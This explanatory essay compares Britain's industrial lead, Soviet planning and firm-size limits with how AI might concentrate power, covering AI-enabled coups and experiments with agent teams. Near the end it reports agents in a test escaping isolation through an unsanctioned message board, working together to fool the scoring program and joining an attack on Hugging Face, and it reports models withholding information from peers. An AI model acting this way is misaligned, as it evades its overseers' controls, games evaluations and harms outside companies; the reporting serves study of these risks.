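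## Industrial Britain: how a technological lead was gained and lost

Britain's industrial lead lasted for most of the nineteenth century and covered cotton, iron, coal, engines and ships, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and covered a single weapon. Britain's rivals eventually overtook it, which makes it a natural example for people who expect technological leads to fade, but it built the largest empire in history while it was ahead.

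### How large the lead was

The usual estimates come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing, in per cent.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
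| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

In 1913, Britain accounted for 14.0 per cent of world industrial production and Germany for 17.7 per cent, according to the *Modern History Sourcebook*. British output roughly doubled between about 1870 and the eve of the First World War, but other countries' output grew faster.

The early figures for China and India are especially rough, because most production there was handicraft that nobody counted. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which reprints Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, calls the data "far from perfect" but treats the basic trends as reliable. Angus Maddison's estimates of total output, which include farming and services and also depend on sparse records, give Britain a much smaller share of the world total, at about 5 per cent in 1820, 9 per cent in 1870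 and 8 per cent in 1913. Britain ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people by 1913, although on Maddison's figures it never produced a tenth of the world's output.

### Why the lead grew

Britain's lead came from machines for spinning cotton, steam engines, iron smelted with coal instead of charcoal, and tools that could cut metal precisely. Progress in one of these often helped the others. *Industrial policy on the frontier* (Kelly and O'Rourke, 2023) traces one such chain back to the Royal Navy, which wanted cannon that would not explode on crowded gun decks and tested every one it bought. The ironmaster John Wilkinson used steam power to blow more air into furnaces, which made better iron. In 1774 he patented a way of boring a cannon out of a solid casting, then used the same technique to make the cylinder of James Watt's steam engine. Steam engines drained coal mines and blew air into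 furnaces, so better engines made coal and iron cheaper, which in turn made engines cheaper.

Trade and naval power also reinforced each other. From 1660 the Navigation Acts reserved much of England's trade for English ships. Between 1670 and 1780 Britain's share of the European merchant fleet rose from 12 to 26 per cent, while the Dutch share fell from 40 to 12 per cent. By the early nineteenth century, taxes on overseas trade supplied more than half of Britain's indirect tax revenue, which helped to pay for the navy that protected the trade. This resembles the self-reinforcing lead that RAND describes, but much of Britain's lead was accidental. In 1721 Parliament banned the wearing of cotton cloth to protect wool producers but exempted a mixture of cotton and linen, and the British cotton industry grew up under this exemption.

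British inventors had trouble keeping rivals out. Kelly and O'Rourke report that courts sided with the patent holder in only a third of judgments between 1750 and 1829. James Hargreaves failed to get a patent on the spinning jenny, and Richard Arkwright lost his patents on the water frame and the carding machine. Other British manufacturers could copy these machines, so no single company owned Britain's lead.

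### The bans on emigration and machinery

The British government tried to stop the same methods from going abroad. In 1696 it banned exports of the stocking frame, a knitting machine with more than 2,000 parts. In 1719, after French attempts to recruit British craftsmen, it banned skilled workers from emigrating. An act of 1781 extended the export ban to all textile machinery and to models and plans of it, and another in 1785 added metalworking technology. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

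Kelly and O'Rourke judge the bans a failure. Exporters hid machine parts among legal goods, misdescribed them or bribed customs officers. A craftsman who travelled without his tools looked like any other workman. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes how Samuel Mearbeck brought his cutlery tools to Boston. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a satirical poem that blames false oaths on the people who impose them.

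A customs official named Deane told Parliament in 1824 that smugglers evaded the machinery law "in numberless instances", and he still held that view 17 years later. According to the repeal debate in Hansard, the law covered old and clumsy machines but omitted valuable new ones. Smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, according to Jeremy's research, cited in the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*. Jeremy concluded that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the policy sacrificed British machine makers to protect the people who used the machines.

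The bans may still have prolonged Britain's lead somewhat. In 1830 Belgium, the most industrial country on the Continent, produced little more than half as much per person as Britain. But the Napoleonic Wars and a shortage of skilled mechanics also held the Continent back, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects from those of the bans.

The failure of these bans is weaker evidence against today's chip controls than it may seem. A good craftsman could rebuild a spinning jenny from memory, but a machine for making advanced chips has thousands of parts, many made by specialists in other countries. According to the blog post, Britain's customs and intelligence services could also rarely catch offenders, while many foreign firms now obey American rules for fear of the penalties.

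### How the followers caught up

William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, was one of those who left illegally. According to *A History of Western Society*, he and his sons began building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799, 25 years before British law would have allowed him to leave. In 1817 his son John built a large industrial business in Liège. Before then, Napoleon's blockade of British goods had protected French and Belgian cotton spinners from their strongest competitor for several years.

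German chemical firms also started by copying. In the 1860s they produced synthetic dyes that chemists in Britain and France had discovered, and Germany had no national patent law to stop them until 1877. The new law protected the process for making a chemical but not the chemical itself, so a firm could sell a rival's dye if it found another way to make it. German firms then set up research laboratories and hired graduates of publicly funded institutes. By the First World War they and their foreign subsidiaries made 90 per cent of the world's dyes. Kelly and O'Rourke think British patent law helped the German firms stay ahead, because it let foreigners patent a dye in Britain without producing it there. Foreigners took out 600 British patents on coal-tar dyes between 1891 and 1895 and made none of those dyes in Britain.

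The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks spectacular new industries like cotton get too much attention. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview, he argues that the gradual spread of iron, metalworking and mechanisation through the whole economy did more than the cotton boom to put Britain ahead. All three were general-purpose technologies, which many industries could use. He explains the rise of the United States in the same way. Many kinds of American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to work with them.

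Bairoch's figures fit this argument. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, industrial output per person in 1913 was 126 in the United States, 115 in Britain and 85 in Germany, even though Germany dominated the most scientific industry of the age. But the United States also had abundant coal and ore and a huge home market behind high tariffs, so adoption was not its only advantage. Britain's rise is hard to use as a test of Ding's view because Britain led in both inventing and adopting.

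Bairoch's figures show roughly how much of the catch-up came from the followers speeding up and how much from Britain slowing down.

| Industrial output per person | Growth per year, 1830–60 | Growth per year, 1860–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Belgium | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Germany | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| United States | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Neither Britain's slowdown nor the faster growth of Germany and the United States would alone have ended Britain's lead. If Britain had slowed down as it did but Germany and the United States had continued at their earlier rates, they would have reached only about 37 and 43 by 1913, against Britain's 115. If they had sped up as they did but Britain had kept its earlier pace, Britain would have reached nearly 340, far above the American figure of 126.

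Diffusion explains much of the followers' acceleration, because they could adopt machines that already worked, although they also invented new ones. The British slowdown is harder to interpret. Diminishing returns probably account for some of it, since a country can mechanise its spinning only once, but British firms were also losing sales to new foreign competitors, some of them protected by tariffs. The United States overtook Britain and kept advancing, so industrial technology as a whole had not reached a ceiling, unlike American power stations around 1970.

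Population also mattered. In 1900 the United States already made more goods than Britain, although it made only 69% as much per person, because it had nearly twice as many people. A small country has to be much more productive than a large one to match its total output.

### China and Afghanistan in 1842

Long before its industrial rivals caught up, Britain used its technology against countries that had not industrialised. In 1839 the Chinese government tried to stop British merchants from selling opium, and Britain went to war. China probably still made more goods than Britain, since Bairoch estimates that the two countries drew level only around 1860. But Britain had steamboats. In an article summarised in *Imperialism and War Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick considers them a major factor in the British victory, because they let a fairly small force control large areas of a country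 that depended on its rivers.

In the summer of 1842, steamers helped bring British warships up the Yangzi to the Grand Canal, where they cut the grain route to Beijing. In August the Chinese government signed the Treaty of Nanjing, which gave Hong Kong to Britain, opened five ports to British trade and promised 21 million silver dollars in compensation. To get these terms, Britain only had to win at a place vital to the Chinese government, not outproduce China. One of Christiano's critics made the same point about AI projects.

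Seven months before the treaty, Britain had lost an army in Afghanistan. British forces had invaded in 1839 and put a ruler of their choice on the throne in Kabul. On 6 January 1842, after an uprising, some 15,000 soldiers and camp followers set out through the snow for the British garrison at Jalalabad. Most of them died, 5,000 in a single five-mile gully, according to The New York Review of Books. A week later the garrison saw one wounded man, Dr William Brydon, crossing the plain. Burton's *On the First Anglo-Afghan War, 1839-42* notes that the Afghans had taken several dozen others prisoner, although legend made Brydon the only British survivor.

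Afghanistan had no river like the Yangzi where Britain could use steamboats. *Beyond the Khyber Pass* describes British artillery and cavalry as almost useless in the steep passes. The Afghans' long, handmade muskets were deadly at up to 500 yards, according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghan musket survives as symbol of insurgent history*, while the standard British musket had a range of 200 yards. A second British force reached Kabul that autumn and burned its bazaar as punishment, but Britain could not govern the country. The force went home, and the ruler whom the British had deposed soon returned.

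Headrick's *Power over Peoples* gives two reasons why superior technology has often failed to produce control. The technology may work only in a particular environment, or the people under attack may respond in ways the attacker did not expect. Portuguese sailing ships had the advantage in the Indian Ocean for a century but could not defeat Muslim galleys in the Red Sea. The weapons and methods that conquered Mexico and Peru for Spain failed in Chile. This is different from diminishing returns, because even the first steamboat would have been worthless in the Afghan mountains, although a tenth was still worth having on the Yangzi.

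However, technology did not keep failing in the same places. In its review of Headrick's work, Connections lists better communications, faster troop movement and ways of keeping Europeans alive in the tropics among the tools of later conquests.

### What outlasted the lead

Britain kept its naval power and overseas connections after losing its industrial lead, and it held Hong Kong until 1997, more than eighty years later. Kelly and O'Rourke argue that Germany would have won the First World War if chemical technology had decided it. But the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which both sides needed for explosives and fertiliser, while Britain could still buy wheat and explosives from North America.

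The effects lasted longest in countries that could not choose their own policies. The threat of American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but Japan kept its own government, which hired foreign engineers and sent naval officers to study steelmaking at Krupp in Germany and Armstrong in Britain. The state-owned Yawata steelworks opened in 1901 and lost money for ten years, then became central to Japanese industry. India, under British rule, could not set its own tariffs, and its industrial output per person fell from 7 to 2 on Bairoch's scale between 1750 and 1913. British rule cannot be the whole explanation, because output per person also fell in China, from 8 to 3, and China never became a colony. Both countries faced competition from cheap machine-made goods, and treaties with the Western powers limited China's tariffs too.

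Germany and the United States needed about half a century to close most of the gap with Britain, but poorer countries took much longer. Bénétrix's *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* finds that less industrialised countries tended to catch up between 1920 and 1990, fastest between 1950 and 1973. The methods they needed had existed for generations, so the speed at which technology spread among industrial rivals was a poor guide to how soon other countries would benefit.

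People who expect AI to disperse power can point out that Britain lost its lead despite trying to keep its methods secret. Those who expect AI to concentrate power can reply that a temporary lead was enough to build an empire. Tom Davidson uses Britain's rise to argue that one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) examines whether AI will open a gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. It also reports that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the data behind that figure cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Yet seven countries had models among the best 200, and Israel, the furthest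 behind of these, trailed the United States by only 11 months.

Use of AI is spread differently again. The United States generates 19 per cent of ChatGPT traffic, while all low-income countries together accounted for less than 1 per cent of generative AI use in 2024, partly because they lack electricity. If Ding is right about adoption, low use in poor countries may matter more for a new divergence than the gap between the leading laboratories. The Council does not settle the question it asks. It also mostly leaves out AI that could do all human work, the case that worries pessimists most, and it treats American dominance as the goal of policy rather than a danger.

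In 1880 German industry produced as much per person as British industry had in 1830, so Germany was fifty years behind, and Britain produced 3.5 times as much per person. The Council also reports that the computing power used to train an AI model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer only 11 months ahead trains with 3.6 times as much computing power as the follower, a ratio similar to Britain's lead in output. Whether its models are also close to 3.6 times as useful depends on the returns to computing power, which we cannot infer from British and German factory output.

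## Soviet planning and the size limits of organisations

Unlike the rulers of the British Empire, the Soviet government tried to run its economy as a single organisation. From the late 1920s until shortly before its collapse in 1991, it owned almost all industry and told factories what to make, what to make it from and who would receive it. If organisations always became more efficient as they grew, Soviet industry should have outperformed every private company. Organisations stop gaining from growth partly because human staff misunderstand instructions, hide information and pursue their own aims, which is why AI matters to this question.

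### Balancing an economy by hand

Gosplan, the state planning agency, used "material balances". For each product, planners listed the expected supply (production, stocks and imports) and the expected uses (factories, building sites and exports), then changed the figures until the two totals matched. They did this by hand on balance sheets, as the blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes.

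A change to one balance upsets others. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.05 tonnes of steel for mining equipment. To deliver 100 more tonnes of steel, planners need 80 more tonnes of coal, which take 4 more tonnes of steel, which take 3.2 more tonnes of coal, and so on. With two products, the corrections quickly become negligible, and the totals settle at about 104 tonnes of steel and 83 of coal. With thousands of products, each correction required many others, and planners had time for only a few rounds. They closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to manage with less or by cutting supplies to low-priority industries, usually those making consumer goods.

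Gosplan kept the work manageable by tracking relatively few goods. In the later Soviet decades it drew up balances for roughly 2,000 groups of products and left tens of thousands of others to the ministries and a separate supply agency. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012) quotes the economist Alec Nove, who put the number of distinct products in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball-bearing and each size of brown shoe. If Gosplan's groups had covered everything, the average group would have contained 6,000 products. A balance could show enough bearings in total while a tractor factory stood idle because it lacked one size.

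The figures in the balances came from factory managers, who had good reasons to falsify them. Managers who met their targets could win promotion, a bonus or a transfer to Moscow, and those who missed them risked demotion or a posting to the provinces (under Stalin, sometimes death). This encouraged managers to understate what their factories could produce and overstate what they needed. Because deliveries were unreliable, managers also hoarded materials and workers, which made shortages worse for everyone else. Planners responded by raising a factory's target whenever the factory beat it. A manager who made 110 tonnes against a target of 100 might face a target of 110 the next year, so it was safer to make 102 and hide the rest.

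Targets also rewarded quantity over quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, observes that a manager judged by the number of products should prefer ten million defective ones to 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the review treats allocation as the main problem.

### Hayek's objection and Kantorovich's prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never collect the facts they needed, because much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A foreman knows that a machine is free this week, and a shipper knows of a half-empty ship. Such facts rarely appear in statistics, and they have often changed by the time a report reaches the capital. Hayek thought market prices avoided this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though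 few know why.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already found a way to calculate prices without a market. In 1939, while advising a plywood trust, he worked out the method now called linear programming, which finds the most valuable combination of outputs that limited resources allow. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour and 150 planks. A table worth 3 takes one hour and two planks, and a chair worth 2 takes one hour and one plank. The most valuable plan is to make 50 tables and 50 chairs, worth a total of 250.

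The same calculation gives each resource a "shadow price", the amount by which one more unit would raise the total. With an extra plank the workshop could make 51 tables and 49 chairs, worth 251, so the shadow price of a plank is 1. The shadow price of an hour is also 1. Suppose somebody proposes a stool that takes one hour and one plank and is worth 1.5. At shadow prices it costs 2 to make, so the manager can reject it without seeing the rest of the plan. Kantorovich's followers hoped that planners could set prices in this way for the whole economy and let factories make their own decisions.

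This would have reproduced what Hayek admired about prices, but the planners would still have needed accurate figures for every factory's hours and planks before calculating anything.

### What a faster computer could fix

Shalizi asked how much computation a full plan would take. The best general guarantee for solving a linear programme is a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

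where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* the number of constraints and ε the error the planners will tolerate. If the constraints grow along with the quantities, the work grows as *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes. Shalizi generously called it one second.

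The plan would have needed more than 12 million variables, because it also had to track where goods were. A winter coat in Smolensk is of no use to somebody in Moscow. If the plan distinguishes a thousand locations, it has 12 billion variables and takes about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years, to compute. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because the error tolerance, ε, enters the formula only through its logarithm. Calculating the shadow prices alone is no easier than calculating the whole plan.

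A computer a thousand times faster than the one in Shalizi's example would finish in a year, and a state could use far more than a desktop machine if the work could be split efficiently among many processors. This obstacle therefore shrinks as computing improves. But planners who wanted a million times as many variables would need 10^21 times the original computation. Economies of scale also make the mathematics harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, and no known method can quickly solve all large planning problems with such fixed costs. The industries that benefit most from scale are therefore among the hardest to include in a plan.

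More computing power helps much less with the other two obstacles Shalizi describes. One is that people lie about what their factories can do, and there is no good mathematical way to deal with this. The other is the choice of goals. A computer can maximise the value of output only after somebody has decided how many bicycles a refrigerator is worth, and likewise for millions of other goods. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials would have to fill in the details, and those also involve judgments about whose needs matter more. A dictator cannot form an opinion on 12 million products either. In practice, Soviet officials settled such questions through bargaining and favouritism.

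Inefficiency did not disperse power inside the Soviet Union. A company that grows too large to run efficiently loses customers to smaller rivals, but the Communist Party banned rival parties and stayed in control for about seventy years. The inefficiency mattered mainly in competition with other countries, because slower growth left the Soviet state with less to spend on weapons and its allies.

### How instructions get lost in a hierarchy

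Market economies involve a lot of planning too. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that most people in capitalist countries work inside organisations, where managers direct them. A company has a simpler goal than a state, since it can compare towels and bicycles by the profit they bring, but it still has to pass information up and instructions down.

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that losses along this chain limit the size of firms. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out his model. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a line. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Managers lose detail in a similar way when they summarise reports for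 their superiors. As a firm grows, an executive also has to give less attention to each part of it.

Williamson used α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. In a firm with *n* levels, instructions pass through *n* − 1 hand-offs, so the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

A = α^(n − 1)

A firm with seven levels has six hand-offs. If each preserves 95 per cent, together they preserve about 74 per cent, so the firm wastes about a quarter of its workers' effort from the point of view of the person at the top.

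Growth then has a limit even if nothing else gets worse. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, each production worker earns $60,000, and pay rises by half at each level. The total wage bill, including managers, is about $70,600 per production worker. If a perfectly directed worker produces $100,000 of value after materials, the firm makes money as long as more than 70.6 per cent of the top manager's intentions are carried out.

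| Levels | Production workers | Intentions carried out | Profit per production worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 90% | $19,700 | $2 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 81% | $10,900 | $109 million |
| 7 | 1 million | 74% | $2,900 | $2.9 billion |
| 8 | 10 million | 70% | −$750 | −$7.5 billion |

The firm should stop at seven levels, but this result is extremely sensitive to α. If α is 90 per cent per hand-off, the best size is four levels and 1,000 production workers. If it is 99 per cent, the firm could keep adding levels until it had hired everyone on Earth. A modest improvement in how faithfully people pass on and follow instructions could therefore remove the limit in practice, if each manager could still supervise ten people and customers still paid the same price.

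Some economists deny that control loss has to limit size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that there is no limit if employees cannot tell when their supervisors are watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, which goes further than Williamson's claim. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and gets worse answers. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight runs out of ten. But it did not collapse in an earlier version, and did so only when they assumed that poorer questions distort the answers more than proportionally, so the simulation is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

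Evidence from real companies is consistent with a size limit that changes over time. Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested Williamson's ideas on American firms. By his account, none then had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Amazon has since passed a million employees.

### Workers that share their owner's goals

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI could remove most of the limit on the size of organisations. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. Companies could gain from growing because they would spread their fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributed most of that cost to people wanting different things, which leads them to hide information, check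 up on one another and compete for position. If every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, those costs would nearly vanish. Dai could see no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of a single AGI should not run the entire economy.

Part of the gain would come from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only source of a component, which costs it $20 to make, and sells it to another company that has the only right to sell the finished product. If customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of $*P*, the first company makes the most profit by charging $60 for the component, and the second then charges $80 for the product. They sell 20 units and make $1,200 between them. If they merge, the most profitable price for the product is $60. They sell 40 units and make $1,600, so both the owners and the customers gain. Human companies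 often give up such gains because a larger firm is harder to run.

Dai also expected governments to notice. A country might nationalise its industry, put one AGI in charge and outgrow countries that refused to do the same. If several countries had similar AI, they could all do this and none would pull ahead, but each might end up with an economy controlled by very few people.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on the post, doubted that shared goals would be enough. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled less because employees had different aims than because the company's plan was too large and complicated for anyone to understand. Dai replied that a loyal company could let its divisions operate almost as separate firms and coordinate only where that was useful. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were the larger problem, but still expected competition law and opposition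 from voters to hinder such mergers. Dai acknowledged that the Soviet Union was a warning against such theories, since many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to win.

Williamson's model supports Shah on one point and Dai on another. Williamson said that control loss would persist even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, because messages still get distorted and nobody at the top can read everything. But software can copy a message exactly, and an AI system can read far more reports than an executive. AI would not need to eliminate the loss, since cutting it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent at each hand-off was enough to remove the limit in the example above. Loyal AI would also deal with the lying that Shalizi thought mathematics could not solve, but whoever gave the orders would still choose the goals.

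### The people a ruler needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss human disobedience as a safeguard against coups. A person who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. A leader with obedient AI soldiers and administrators would not need such people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues warn of AI systems with secret loyalties and of leaders who keep the most capable systems to themselves. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control them.

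Their argument does not depend on Dai's, in which loyal AI matters because it makes a large organisation more efficient. A coup leader could accept great waste, as the Soviet leadership did, if the AI forces were strong enough and obeyed orders. The low α that wastes effort in Williamson's model of a company also protects the public when soldiers are ordered to shoot at a crowd.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders was never a reliable safeguard, since many soldiers have fired on crowds. It also works only if those who refuse can affect the outcome. Replacing half of an army with machines may be enough to remove the safeguard if the machines can defeat the other half.

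### Teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents (programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps) provide the first direct evidence on whether AI workers escape the limits of human organisations. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and computing budget. The average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3 per cent), but the effect varied very widely.

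| Task | Effect of using a team instead of one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Teams did well in finance because one agent could read the news while another read company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in order, and a team used its computing budget discussing them. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, teams could therefore become less useful for any given task, although people then give the models harder ones. Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so they tested how best to divide it, not how much a rich owner would gain by paying for more.

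Even perfectly loyal copies cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, *N* workers finish a task

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one, where *p* is the fraction of the work that they can do at the same time. If *p* is 0.9, five agents are at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and a million are less than ten times as fast. If *p* is 0.5, no number of agents can do better than twice as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams on tasks of both kinds and found that they generally gained more from extra agents when the work was more parallel, though results varied with the model.

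Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and allows for teams in which that number has a hard ceiling. Correlated errors can produce such a ceiling. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and adding more never raises the figure above five. An owner could mix different models to get more independent opinions, but would then lose some of the uniformity that Dai's argument relies on.

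Large teams of agents have already achieved a great deal on work that divides well and is easy to check. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Anthropic used dozens of agents under one researcher to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A proof splits into thousands of smaller statements, and a program accepts or rejects the proof of each. Agents can therefore use each other's results without having to trust each other, and errors do not accumulate across hand-offs. Most work in a company or a ministry has no such checker. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with a coordinator that reviewed the others' work limited errors better than teams whose members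 worked alone.

Copies of the same model do not automatically share goals. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of the same model in a game where each needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Across eight models, groups achieved between 6 and 79 per cent of the maximum possible result. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50.

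When the experimenters' software answered every request for information automatically, both models exceeded 90 per cent, so they could do the tasks. When the software made the requests and the models had to answer them, both stayed below 20 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models withheld information. That is probably right for o3, but o3-mini did much worse with automatic requests than without them, so the large number of requests may have caused some of its failure. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, as it might in a human company. These were models from 2025, and Dai was writing about AI that reliably does what its owner wants. The experiment is a reason not to assume that copies will cooperate, but it doesn't show a limit on what they could achieve if they did.

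In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many had impossible tasks and worked together to look for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

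The agents developed something like a management structure. One agent, the coordinator, handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, although the coordinator complained of too much duplicated effort. METR had to analyse the records with AI tools that were often unreliable, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

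The message board supports Dai's expectation that AI agents can cooperate in large numbers, but undermines the assumption that they would do so for their owner. The agents shared a goal because they faced the same test, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. A ruler who replaced officials with agents like these would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order, but might find the agents working together on something else. Their disobedience would be a poor substitute for officials' refusal as a safeguard, because it had nothing to do with protecting the public.

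AI can also reduce the number of people whose consent a leader needs without replacing all of them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model, predicts that AI will favour smaller teams, because each person's larger output gives colleagues more to check and combine. It suggests that five engineers with the best agents could match fifty without them. If five people do the work of fifty, power becomes more concentrated because forty-five fewer people are in a position to object.

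## Chess, forecasting and leadership: what greater ability buys

Obedient AI could help a ruler even if it were no smarter than the soldiers and officials it replaced. Many people also fear AI so much more intelligent than humans that its owner could outwit everyone else. One reply is that intelligence has diminishing returns, because beyond some point a better mind can do little more with the same information. That point seems to come much later in chess than in predicting elections, and researchers disagree about how late it comes in running a company or a country.

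### Chess ratings and computing power

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, which predict results through the formula

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where *D* is the stronger player's rating lead and *E* is that player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. A player with a lead of 400 points can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent gets.

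Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. Steady gains in rating took exponentially more computing power partly because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to consider. If each side always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means considering a million.

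Together, the rating formula and this estimate imply that the odds in favour of the better-equipped program equal the ratio of its computing power to its opponent's, raised to the power 0.6. This is Tullock's contest formula with an exponent *m* of about 0.6, so returns diminish from the start.

| Advantage in computing power | Rating lead | Odds in favour | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
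| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98% |

The estimate probably overstates the effect of computing power, because software also improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue needed far more computing power to reach that level a few years later.

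Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. In July 2021 Stockfish 13 was rated 3547, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen at his best is about 98 per cent, although engines and people rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be exactly comparable.

Between two very strong engines, a similar improvement may hardly affect the results, because most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose that the better of two engines wins 10 games in 100, loses 2 and draws 88. It wins five times as often as it loses, but it scores only 54 out of 100, equivalent to a rating lead of 28 points. A player good enough to force a draw is safe from a much cleverer opponent, as a defender who has repaired every flaw in a program is safe from a better-equipped attacker.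 Humans are far from that level in chess, so engines still beat them.

### What nobody can predict

Prediction has a different kind of limit. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. Forecasters often score predictions by their squared error, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected squared error is

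p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, here 0.21, is *irreducible error*, which no amount of skill can remove. A forecaster who says 50 per cent has an expected error of 0.25, and one who says 60 per cent has 0.22. A perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better than the second.

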